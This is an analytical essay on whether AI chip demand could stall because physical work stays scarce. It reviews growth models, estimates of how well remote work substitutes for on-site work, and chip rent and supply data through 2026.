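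Restrepo's result depends on surplus computing being able to do physical work. He assumes that computers can control machinery wherever a task requires it, and where necessary he treats "computing" as a bundle of computing and energy. He does not treat robots as a separate input that someone has to build. His result therefore describes an economy where the robots AI needs are already available, and does not show that such an economy will arrive.

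Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that physical work is much harder to automate than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing and moving, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics or logic. In Bara's numerical example, AI needs 10^14 arithmetic operations to replace an hour of cognitive work and 10^21, ten million times as many, to replace an hour of physical work. The world's computing supply starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20%, or about 22% a year. People supply a billion hours of labour.

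The number of years until AI can take over a type of work is

years = ln(operations needed ÷ operations available now) / 0.2

Cognitive work needs 10^23 operations a year, which is ten times the initial supply and takes 11.5 years to reach. Physical work needs 10^30, which is 100 million times the initial supply and takes 92 years to reach.

Both dates depend heavily on the assumptions. If computing doubled every year, they would arrive sooner, in 3.3 and 27 years. At Bara's growth rate, each tenfold change in the computing a task needs moves its date by 11.5 years. He cites a range of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for controlling a robot, and his figure for an hour of physical work is near the upper end. At the lower end, the date for physical work would be 64 years away.

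Bara's starting figures also have problems. He cites a world AI capacity of about 10^22 operations per second but then uses that number as the total for a year, which makes the supply about 30 million times too small. His billion hours of labour is the work of only 500,000 full-time employees. If the figures are corrected to a full year of computing and about 3.5 billion workers, the world would already have enough computing for all the cognitive work. Reaching enough for physical work would take about 50 years at Bara's growth rate, or 14 if computing doubled annually. The example shows that a long gap between cognitive and physical automation is possible, but its dates have little value as forecasts.

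Bara also considers physical work that computing can never do. His example sets σ to 1 and gives cognitive and physical work equal weight, so output would grow half as fast as computing, or about 10% a year. The value of an additional unit of computing would halve about every seven years. The price of computing has been halving about every two years, so buying could continue. If the amount of computing doubled every year, the value of an additional unit would also halve every two years, and the gap between value and price would stop widening.

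### Why the best investment in GATE is so large

In *GATE*, the growth of computing depends on investment, whereas Restrepo and Bara take it as given. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and ordinary capital to give people the most valuable consumption over time. AI trained with more computing can do harder tasks, and with enough it can do every task. The computing not used for training runs "digital workers" that do the tasks.

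In the model in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner's best investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data centres. Simulated world growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%.

Epoch AI's model can produce these results even when σ is only about 0.6, because complementarity raises the reward for automating whatever tasks remain. In Kording and Marinescu's model, it lowers the value of additional AI because the physical tasks stay scarce. If AI did 90% of tasks in unlimited quantities and people continued to do the other 10%, Epoch AI's value for complementarity implies that the economy's combined labour input would level off at about 35 times its starting level. If AI could also do the last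 10%, there would be no limit. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and the planner spends heavily at the start to reach full automation sooner.

The same parameter would imply a much lower limit if AI could never do physical tasks. If AI did only the 34% of tasks that are remote in the worked example, the combined labour input would level off at 1.9 times its starting level, or 2.9 times if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. The size of the investment therefore depends on assuming that AI will eventually do every task and that the complementarity parameter never changes.

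One optional setting comes close to testing the stall argument. It makes the planner believe there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks. When Potlogea and Ho combined it with a setting that reduces the perceived benefits of research, initial AI investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. So even a planner with serious doubts about full automation would spend trillions of dollars on AI, because the gains would be so large if it happened.

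When Potlogea and Ho also prevented displaced workers from changing tasks, growth still reached 12% a year once AI could do 40% of tasks. They conclude that bottlenecks slow growth less than they had expected. But they consider the model's default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They also cannot identify the main reason actual investment is so much lower than the planner's. One possible reason they give is the cost of automating physical tasks that need robots.

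In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI acknowledges that the model treats disembodied AI as a perfect substitute for people in every task, though AI would probably need equipment such as robots, and calls the resulting spending unrealistic. The paper lists other omissions. The model does not separate manual from cognitive tasks, partly because there are no good data on the value of physical work and the productivity of robots. It uses a single, constant measure of complementarity between tasks, though the relationships between tasks would probably change as AI spreads. It also omits technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster. Because a planner makes all the decisions, the model has no market price for computing, so it cannot show whether that price would fall to the cost of a chip.

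### How severe a bottleneck would have to be

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine objections to the idea that AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite bottlenecks often don't calculate how much growth those bottlenecks would still allow.

Output can grow very fast before it reaches a limit. If physical work limited output to five times its present level, the economy could still grow by 30% a year for six years. A ceiling 52% above the present level, as in the worked example with σ = 0.5, would allow only about a year and a half of such growth. Only a bottleneck about that severe, or a slow spread of AI, would prevent a large burst of growth.

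Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate how cheap AI workers would need to be. In their model, digital workers can do any job, technology does not improve, and investment pays for more workers and more ordinary capital. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

cost of one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They estimate that enough computing to match a human brain would cost about $15,000, which requires a saving rate of about 20%. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

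The $15,000 covers computing and electricity but not a robot body. If each worker also needed a $25,000 robot, the total cost would be $40,000 and the required saving rate would double to about 40%. Expensive robots would make growth of 30% a year much harder to reach, but growth could still be very fast by historical standards.

Scarce land and minerals are a weaker obstacle. Trammell and Korinek calculate long-run growth in an economy where machines can replace people in production but natural resources are fixed and receive 5% of income. Every 1% of annual improvement in technology then produces 20% annual growth in output. With a fixed human workforce and capital receiving a third of income, as it roughly does today, the same improvement produces only 1.5%. Growth is faster with machines because past output can be used to build more of them.

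These calculations make a strong case that land, saving and the cost of computing would not prevent very large growth once machines could replace every kind of worker. They are much weaker evidence about AI without robots, because they assume machines can already do physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century.

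| Model | Treatment of physical work | Does growth stall? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kording and Marinescu | People do it, with a fixed stock of machines | Yes, but possibly after a large boom | At σ = 0.6, physical work limits output |
| Korinek and colleagues | People do it; no advances in robotics | Not by 2030 | AI is still spreading through cognitive work |
| Restrepo | Computing can do all of it | No | Surplus computing moves into physical tasks |
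| Bara | Needs ten million times as much computing, or always needs people | It slows but does not stop | At σ = 1, more thinking always raises output |
| *GATE* | Not separated from cognitive work | No | Enough computing automates every task |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Digital workers can do it | Probably not, if they are cheap enough | Investment keeps expanding the workforce |
| Trammell and Korinek | Machines can replace people | No | Machines build more machines, and land takes a small share of income |

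## Statistical estimates: how well remote work replaces work on site

Economists have not directly measured how easily thinking replaces physical work, but most of their estimates of closely related quantities are well above the σ = 0.6 that Kording and Marinescu used. The difference is large enough to change the answer, since chip buying in the worked example stops early at σ = 0.5 and never stops at σ = 4.

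However, nobody has observed σ at the scale relevant to the argument about a stall, because no economy has had cognitive work grow a hundredfold or thousandfold while physical capacity hardly grew. Researchers also have to use remote work, which people can do from home with a computer, as a stand-in for cognitive work. For example, the statistics count a surgeon's whole operation as work on site, including the decision about where to cut.

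### How much work is remote

In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified almost 1,000 American occupations using surveys in which workers described their jobs. They ruled out remote work for an occupation if it met any of fifteen conditions, such as most workers being outdoors every day. The remaining occupations account for 37% of US jobs and, because they pay better than average, 46% of wages. They include every computing job and no construction jobs.

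Dingel and Neiman call 37% an upper bound because their conditions exclude only jobs that people clearly cannot do at home. For example, they count 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers as able to work remotely. Classifying teachers as unable to work remotely would lower the total by about six percentage points.

Barnett's figure of 34%, from his essay for Epoch AI, counts tasks instead of occupations. GPT-4o labeled the tasks, and Barnett checked a small random sample of the labels by hand. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations, and the top three were all remote in only 18%.

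Most occupations, like plumbing, mix remote and on-site tasks. An AI that took over the remote tasks would free part of the worker's day, but someone would still have to do the on-site work. Within such a job, the two kinds of task look more like complements than substitutes, at least until firms reorganise the work.

### The pandemic as an experiment

Barnett bases his high estimate of σ mainly on the COVID pandemic. US output fell by about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, while roughly a third of workers went remote. He argues that if remote and on-site work were complements, output would have fallen much more when so many people left their workplaces.

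The production function gives an idea of how much the pandemic's shift to remote work would reduce output at different values of σ. Before the pandemic, about 5% of American workers mainly worked from home, according to survey data in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and its Consequences* (Davis, Ghent and Gregory, 2021). In May 2020, 35% worked entirely from home, according to a survey that Dingel and Neiman cite. If nothing else changed, remote labour would rise sevenfold and on-site labour would fall by about a third. If both groups also initially earned the same wage, output would fall by 28% at σ = 0.5, 23% at σ = 1, 9% at σ = 4 and 4% at σ = 10.

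By this calculation, the actual drop of 9% implies a σ of about 4. But millions of people stopped working, so the switch to remote work can explain only part of the drop, and Barnett suspects that it caused almost none of it. When he fits the formula to US data since 2008, he gets σ = 12.9. He tells readers to take this number "with a huge grain of salt", because the model is not very robust and covers only one country.

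The more serious difficulty is that the pandemic changed where people worked but left the economy with about as much accounting and bricklaying per worker as before. The experiment therefore shows how well an accountant at home replaces the same accountant in the office, but the stall argument depends on whether more accounting can make up for a shortage of bricklayers. The people who went home also had the jobs best suited to remote work, so their experience reveals little about the jobs that stayed on site.

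Two other problems probably make σ look too high. Heavy US government spending in 2020 kept output from falling further, and Barnett's fit doesn't account for this. Official figures may also not reflect a loss of quality. Barnett gives the example of doctors who saw patients by video instead of in a clinic. Similarly, statisticians value the output of public schools largely by what it costs, and a poor remote lesson can cost as much as a good one in a classroom.

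Barnett raises another possible explanation for the small drop in output. Many people may have been commuting to do tasks they could have done almost as productively from home. In that case, the pandemic revealed that a large share of work can be done remotely, and σ could still be low. He argues that automating remote work would have a very large effect either way.

That is a good answer about the size of the economy, but it doesn't settle whether chips stay profitable. At σ = 0.5, a larger share of remote work raises the ceiling on output but hardly delays the point at which companies stop buying chips. Raising the share from 34% to 60% would move that point only from 10 to 16 times the initial level of cognitive work.

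### Direct estimates for remote workers

*Remote Work and Real Estate Prices* (Ladenburger, 2025) estimates σ from wages in US metropolitan areas between 2015 and 2023. The harder it is to substitute remote workers for other workers, the more sharply their pay should fall as they become more numerous relative to an area's output.

A simple comparison of areas could mislead, because a rise in employers' demand for remote workers would increase both their numbers and their pay. Ladenburger therefore looks for changes in the number of remote workers that came from supply. He predicts these changes from the national rise in remote work and the share of each area's jobs that people could do from home before the pandemic, using Dingel and Neiman's classification.

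The result is σ = 4.4, but it is imprecise. Because the regression measures 1/σ, the reported standard error implies a 95% range for σ from about 2.2 to more than 100. The estimate could also be too high. If better video software raised demand most in cities with many office jobs, remote pay there would have stayed higher for reasons unrelated to substitution.

Davis and colleagues use a different method and reach a similar figure. They study how people whose occupations allow remote work divide their days between home and office when they face different commutes and rents. They estimate a σ of 3.6 between home and office days, with a 95% range from just above 1 to about 6. When they presented an earlier version of the work in July 2021, their estimate was about 5. They call home and office days complements, by which they mean only that the two are not perfectly interchangeable.

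These estimates agree fairly closely, but they share the limitation of the pandemic evidence. Davis and colleagues leave out occupations nobody can do from home, so their figure cannot show whether thinking replaces physical work. Ladenburger includes the output of the whole local economy, which is closer to the measure on which the stall argument depends, but most of the change in his data comes from people doing their old jobs in a new place. Dingel and Neiman expected "important complementarities" between jobs people can do at home and jobs they cannot.

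### Skilled workers and food as stand-ins

Barnett also uses research on skilled and unskilled labour, because people can often do jobs that need a college education remotely. He cites a meta-analysis that pools 682 estimates from 72 studies. Most of the estimates are between 1 and 3, and correcting for publication bias raises the average to about 4. Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to leave out results that look weak or implausible. The published version, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2024), gives a lower bound of 2.

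The same researchers had previously reached the opposite conclusion. In *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021) collected 729 estimates averaging 1.9. After corrections, they put σ for the United States at 0.6 to 0.9, which would make skilled and unskilled labour complements.

The reversal is possible because most of the underlying studies measure 1/σ, which is how much the extra pay of skilled workers falls as they become more common. If errors in the data push 1/σ towards zero, the implied σ becomes very large; one of the collected values is 1,000. In 2021 Havranek and colleagues thought that researchers were leaving out low and negative values of σ, and that the published average was therefore too high. In 2024 they concluded that the published values of 1/σ were too large, and so those of σ were too low. The later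 paper deserves more weight because it is the peer-reviewed version. It is still uncomfortable that the choice between complements and substitutes depended on how they corrected for bias.

Skill is also a poor guide to whether someone can work remotely. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 65% of office and administrative jobs from home, but only 5% of jobs for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners. Skilled workers can replace unskilled ones partly because they can do physical work. Havranek and colleagues note that when σ is above 1, an employer can give a skilled worker a menial job. An engineer can stack shelves, but an AI without a robot can't, so σ could be much lower for AI than for engineers.

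Barnett bases a pessimistic case on food. Food should be among the hardest things to replace with other goods, since a starving person gains little from a refrigerator or a car. Economists often set σ between food and everything else at around 0.5, and Barnett treats this as the lowest plausible value for remote and on-site work.

The figure isn't a true lower bound. It comes from a model of inflation policy in developing countries, where it was more a rough assumption than a measurement, and it describes what shoppers buy rather than how firms produce. Estimates for production can be much lower. In 2017 the economist Enghin Atalay found values close to zero for how readily US industries swap one purchased input for another. Such estimates probably understate how easily firms can switch inputs over a decade, when they have time to redesign their products, but they make values below 0.5 worth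 considering. At σ = 0.3, the economy in Barnett's pessimistic case would grow by about 50% instead of doubling.

### What the estimates imply for output and chips

Barnett projects what would happen if the number of remote workers rose by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and half of the people displaced moved to on-site work. He finds that the US economy would double at σ = 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at σ = 10. Over a decade, growth would average more than 7% a year in the first case and more than 25% in the second. He considers the tenfold expansion more likely.

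The table applies his formula to the main estimates. The last column uses the earlier assumption that a chip initially earns fifty times its cost.

| σ | Basis | Output with 100 times the remote work | Output with 1,000 times | Remote work when chip buying stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Food and other goods | 1.89 | 1.90 | 13 times |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Skilled and unskilled labour, 2021 version | 2.3 to 4.4 | 2.3 to 7.4 | 22 to 170 times |
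| 2 | Skilled and unskilled labour, lower bound in 2024 | 17 | 132 | never stops |
| 4 | Skilled and unskilled labour, average in 2024; close to the direct estimates | 26 | 241 | never stops |
| 10 | Barnett's optimistic case | 31 | 303 | never stops |

The doubling at σ = 0.5 is close to the ceiling of 1.91 that the two-input formula gives once half of the displaced workers have changed jobs. Almost all of that gain comes early. Output is already up by about 80% when companies stop buying chips, at 13 times the initial amount of remote work, and going from 100 to 1,000 times adds less than 1%. Companies would have no reason to build most of the digital workers in Barnett's pessimistic case, so chip buying would stall there too.

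In his optimistic case, with 1,000 times the remote work and σ = 10, output rises about 300-fold although on-site labour grows by only a quarter. On-site workers' share of income falls from 66% to about 0.5%. For this to happen, nearly everything people paid for would have to be something that thinking alone could provide, such as software, advice or entertainment, and people would have to want hundreds of times more of it.

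Barnett thinks the world could have enough chips for ten billion digital workers in the early 2030s. He estimates that they would need about 250 million H100s running at full efficiency, or one chip for every 40 workers. Shulman's comparison with the human brain gives about one worker per chip, which would raise the requirement to ten billion H100s.

### Why today's σ may not last

Even a perfect measurement of σ today could be badly wrong for a hundredfold increase in remote work. Suppose an economy sells only courses, and students don't mind whether they learn online or in a classroom. An online course takes three hours of remote work and one hour on site, looking after the studio and servers. A classroom course takes one hour of remote work and three on site. With 34 hours of remote work and 66 on site, the economy can produce 25 courses, most of them in classrooms.

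As remote work becomes plentiful, people leave the classrooms to run studios, and every four extra hours of remote work add one course. Until remote work had grown almost sixfold, an economist studying this economy would conclude that remote and on-site work were perfect substitutes. By then every course would be online and output would be 2.6 times its starting level, but all 66 on-site hours would be in use, so another hour of remote work would not increase output.

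In this economy nobody gets better or worse at replacing one kind of work with the other. The high σ comes entirely from switching between products, and it disappears when there is nothing left to switch. A real economy has millions of products, so the value of extra thinking would decline gradually instead of dropping to zero at once. Barnett notes that his formula leaves out efficiency gains from automated research, which he expects to make growth faster. But he uses the same σ for the whole thousandfold increase, which data from much smaller changes cannot support.

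### Data that would settle more

A better test would track spending as cognitive work gets cheaper. If σ is constant, the ratio of spending on cognitive work to spending on physical work is proportional to the relative price of cognitive work raised to the power 1 − σ. If that relative price halves, the spending ratio falls by 29% at σ = 0.5, stays the same at σ = 1, and rises eightfold at σ = 4. These outcomes differ enough that even rough data could distinguish them.

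Construction offers one test of whether remote work replaces work on site. Suppose AI halved the price of design and planning. If builders then spent a smaller share of their budgets on design and a larger share on crews, the two would be complements. If they bought so much more design that its share of the budget rose, and they needed fewer hours on site for each house, design would be replacing physical work. Researchers can run a similar test without waiting for better AI by studying firms that gain access to cheap remote workers abroad.

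Such a test works only if the price falls for reasons unrelated to demand and researchers adjust it for quality, since an hour of AI design may be better or worse than an hour of an architect's time. They would also need separate results for each industry, because a national average can hide a limit like the one in the course economy. And they would have to repeat the measurement as prices kept falling, because σ could drift from 4 towards 1, and a stall could then be on the way even though every earlier estimate had ruled it out.

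## The record of spending on computing, from early computers to the chip market of 2026

Calculation, one kind of cognitive work, has been getting cheaper for eighty years, so economists have a long record of how spending responds. William Nordhaus found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of more than one trillion between 1945 and 2006, which is about 40 halvings, or one every 18 months.

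Epoch AI reports that spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% by 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash to about 0.6% by early 2025. Since prices fell throughout, Epoch AI concludes that computing began as a substitute for other things people buy and later became a complement. It suggests that the market became saturated. For example, a second mobile phone is much less useful than the first because a person can only use one at a time.

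The decline after 2000 was mild, though. If the price of computing kept halving every two years, a drop from 1% to 0.6% corresponds to a σ of about 0.94, much closer to 1 than the 0.6 that Kording and Marinescu used. Measuring from 2000 may also exaggerate the decline, because that year was the peak of a bubble.

Spending has since risen again. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. This figure includes buildings, so it is not directly comparable with the 1% for 2000. Epoch AI also estimates part of it by attributing to AI all spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend. More importantly, investment reflects what companies expect chips to earn, and such expectations proved wrong in 2000.

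Epoch AI argues that AI could depart from the old pattern because it can replace workers. Wages are about 60% of US GDP, a hundred times the 0.6% spent on computing hardware. Without robots, the potential market shrinks to jobs that people can do from home. These account for 46% of wages, or about 28% of GDP, which would still be 46 times the 2025 spending on computing hardware.

### One-fifth of a doubling

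In a rough summary of the historical record, Shulman told 80,000 Hours that each time the amount of computing doubled, the computer industry gained "maybe one-fifth of a doubling" in revenue. Since 2^(1/5) is about 1.15, each doubling raised revenue by about 15%, while revenue per unit of computing fell by about 43%.

Over 50 such doublings, revenue per unit would fall about a trillionfold while total revenue rose about a thousandfold. The industry could grow even as the value of each unit collapsed because the cost of making it collapsed too.

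The one-fifth figure also implies a value of σ. In the two-input formula, computing revenue is proportional to C^(1−1/σ) while computing is a small part of the economy, so an exponent of one-fifth gives σ = 1.25. At that value, chip buying in the worked example eventually stops, but only after enormous growth. For any fixed set of uses, σ is probably lower, because the historical revenue includes money from products, such as personal computers and smartphones, that did not exist when the earlier computers were built.

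Shulman argues that the ratio was low because computers could do only a small portion of the economy's tasks and had far less computing power than human brains. He compares earlier machines to the brain of an ant or a flukeworm, so it is not surprising that doubling their number did not double the economy. He expects the ratio to rise from one-fifth "to one or beyond" as AI becomes able to replace people across many tasks. At a ratio of one, doubling the number of chips doubles revenue, so each chip earns as much as before.

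But even if the stall argument is right, the ratio should be close to one at first. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI chips can do any cognitive work but supply only 1% as much as people do. Doubling the chips raises total cognitive work from 1.01 to 1.02 units, so its price barely falls and chip revenue rises by 97%. If chips instead supply four times as much as people, doubling them raises the total from 5 to 9 units, the price falls by two-thirds, and chip revenue drops by a third. A ratio of one in the next few years would therefore confirm Shulman's point about the range of tasks, but it wouldn't show that the ratio would stay there.

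### Chip rents since 2023

AI companies and their suppliers rent chips by the hour, so rental prices show what buyers will pay over time. H100s rented for more than $8 an hour when they were new and scarce, but for about $2 by December 2025. In July 2026, short-term rents for AI chips were more than 40% above a low in February.

The exact figure depends on the kind of rental. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, uses hourly rates from the trading platform Ornn. EconoTimes, a financial news site, covers the autumn in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

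| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Hourly rental | 정 |
| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly rental | 정 |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed transactions | EconoTimes |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate | EconoTimes |
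| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

The two October figures differ by 79 cents, more than most row-to-row changes, so the apparent dip after September may not be real. The recovery from the 2025 low is clearer because it also appears within a single measure.

The recovery in H100 rents surprised most observers, who had expected Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to push rents down because they do more computing per dollar. According to SemiAnalysis, some customers renewed H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. Demand rose as customers began running teams of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Supply also tightened as memory prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. Part of the rise in rents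 therefore came from expensive memory, not from AI becoming more useful.

Some chip rental prices began to fall at the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". *AI*, a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), reports that SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11 and that Anthropic handed back some chips. In early December, brokers told The Information (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*) that AI start-ups might have rented more servers than they could use.

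This could be an early sign of a glut, but new US rules could also explain it. The rules restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and the chips those companies had been renting came back on the market. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) quotes Ornn's head of markets, who saw a small, one-time dip in hourly rentals. The head of one cloud company estimated that the rules might free about a gigawatt of computing, a large amount but too little for an extreme glut. By Ornn's figures, renting a Blackwell B200 cost $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months before. SemiAnalysis recorded a smaller rise, from $5.52 to $6.62.

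### Cheaper thinking and more expensive chips

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Phillips (2026) points out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices fell during 2026 while chip rents rose. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen thirteenfold a year since 2023.

Both trends can continue together if each chip does more work. A chip that produces five times as many tokens, each sold at a third of the price, earns two-thirds more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows this happening. Over a year, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. So far, the extra work per chip has outweighed the lower price of each unit of work, as in the worked example while cognitive work is still scarce.

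One month's figures look more like the old pattern. According to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), customers bought 79% more tokens in November than in October, but the average price fell by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%. Spending therefore grew by about one-eighth of a doubling for each doubling in use, less than Shulman's historical one-fifth. In October, spending had grown by 40%. A price war or a shift towards cheaper models could explain a single month, but a year of similar figures would be good evidence that customers were running out of valuable things to ask for.

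Over longer periods, revenue has grown much faster than computing. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while computing at leading AI companies has grown only about threefold. Each doubling of computing has therefore come with about 2.1 doublings of revenue, ten times Shulman's ratio. Some of Anthropic's growth may come from winning customers from competitors. But Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, put recent revenue growth for leading developers as a group at fivefold a year, which still gives about 1.5 doublings of revenue per doubling of computing.

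Those ratios do not measure the value of one more chip, because the models were improving at the same time. A company can also grow revenue faster than computing by increasing its profit margin, moving chips from research to paying customers, or charging more as chips become scarce. Anthropic's margin on running its models probably rose from 40% in 2025 to more than 80% in 2026 for its Fable model. A dollar of computing brings in $1.67 of revenue at a 40% margin and $5 at an 80% margin. That change alone would explain most of the gap between tenfold and threefold growth, and it can't happen again because margins cannot exceed 100%.

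### Would ten million AI engineers still earn engineers' pay?

In July 2026, optimists about chip demand calculated that if one H100 could do the job of a human software engineer, it should earn over $250,000 a year at current pay, about 15 times its rental cost. At the late-November rent of $2.95 an hour, or about $26,000 a year, the multiple is closer to ten. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because a chip can work all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, Shulman values such a worker at close to a million dollars a year.

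One objection is that 10 million extra software engineers would drive down the value of each. The optimists reply that the same reasoning, applied to people, is the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. Economists generally find that skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run. Newcomers allow everyone to specialise more, and some invent things that make other workers more productive. If AI workers did the same, a chip could keep earning close to an engineer's salary. The optimists concede that this pattern might not hold if very many new workers arrived very quickly.

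The comparison with immigration is partly right, since chips can specialise and invent. But the stall argument requires only that thinking grow much faster than the things it works with, so chips could lose value even if the amount of work isn't fixed.

But immigrants can do physical work as well as cognitive work. An immigrant engineer can carry a sofa, look after a child, or leave software and open a restaurant, and immigrants as a group include builders, nurses and drivers. As Shulman says, doubling a population increases every kind of human work at once, and output can then double or more after investors have built the additional machines. In the two-input formula, cognitive work and physical capacity grow in the same proportion, so pay does not fall. Adding chips increases only cognitive work. Office workers who lose their jobs can move to physical work, but this adds physical capacity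 only until they have all moved.

Highly skilled immigrants are a closer match for chips, because most of them do cognitive work, but they have usually been few compared with the people already working. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, so adding 10 million AI workers would raise the country's cognitive work by about a tenth. In the worked example, its value would then fall by 12% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 2% at σ = 4. The optimists are therefore right about the first 10 million, provided that AI can spread beyond software into other office work. With a billion AI workers, the value would fall by 98% at σ = 0.5 and by 23% at σ = 4. We cannot use research on immigration to judge which estimate is closer to the truth, because no country has ever admitted ten skilled immigrants for every skilled worker it had.

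Software is also an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can write, test and release a program entirely on a computer, while a drug designer has to wait for trials in patients.

### Why chip supply cannot quickly catch up

AI companies' computing grows about threefold each year. Better chip designs and finer circuits give 1.4 times as much computing from the same amount of silicon each year, and new factories raise output by a factor of 1.2. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from makers of advanced chips switching production from phones and other devices to AI. Together, these multiply to about three (1.4 × 1.2 × 1.8 ≈ 3).

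Epoch AI's estimates for the whole world are similar. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year.

The switch from phones to AI can't continue indefinitely. In mid-2026, AI was taking about 60% of the output of N3, one of the most advanced production processes, and its share should reach 86% by the end of 2027, leaving little more to take. New factories can't easily make up the difference, because the supply of the extreme ultraviolet machines they need to print circuits will limit construction until at least 2030. If only the factors of 1.4 and 1.2 remained, computing would grow by 68% a year and double every 16 months instead of every 7 or 8.

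Advanced packaging is also scarce, as is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that four designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's supply of each in 2025, so little was left to divert from other products. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes high-bandwidth memory as a tightening constraint.

An AI company can for a while expand its computing faster than the world total grows by renting a larger share of that total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. Epoch AI warns that companies could run out of additional computing to rent this way within a few years, and that speeding up total production would be hard because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle alone invested $155 billion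 in 2022 and $226 billion in 2024, and their forecasts for 2026 add up to $755 billion.

A slowdown of this kind would keep rents high and also postpone a real stall, leaving twice as long for robots to arrive. If the stock of chips triples each year, it increases tenfold in about two years. At 68% annual growth, the same increase takes four and a half years.

Predictions of lasting scarcity have often failed. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive over the next decade. Simon expected people to find new supplies and substitutes, and he won. Chip supply responds to high prices much more slowly than mining does, so rents could stay high for several years. They would fall once robots could turn sand and ore into computers with little human help.

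### How much a high rent can reveal

The rent for a chip reflects the value of the least valuable job that still gets one, because customers with less valuable jobs drop out as the price rises. When rents exceed the cost of owning and running a chip, as they appear to have done for most of 2026, buyers have not yet reached the point where they should stop adding chips, and they may be far from it. If AI could do an engineer's work on one H100 and rents rose towards $20 an hour, more profitable work would displace low-value uses such as generating short entertainment videos.

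SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost and concludes that chip rents could rise much further before demand dropped. The estimate is an average over work that customers have already chosen because it pays well, so the next chip might do something much less useful.

Today's rents also cannot show where buying would stop. In the earlier example, when chips supply 1% as much cognitive work as people, doubling the chips lowers the value of that work by 1.3% at σ = 0.5 and by less than 0.2% at σ = 4. No one could detect that difference in a market where rents moved by 22% in a single month. Yet at σ = 0.5 buying stops after cognitive work has grown tenfold, while at σ = 4 it never stops. The difference would begin to show in rents only once AI supplied a large part of the world's cognitive work.

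### The AI workforce of 2027

*Compute as People*, a blog post by Milkweed, started from the roughly 4 million H100 equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024. On tasks that AI could already do, half an hour on an H100 replaced about an hour of expert labour. All the chips together could therefore do the work of 8 million people, less than 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers. Milkweed calculated that this share would reach 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027 if the cost of running AI kept falling at least tenfold a year.

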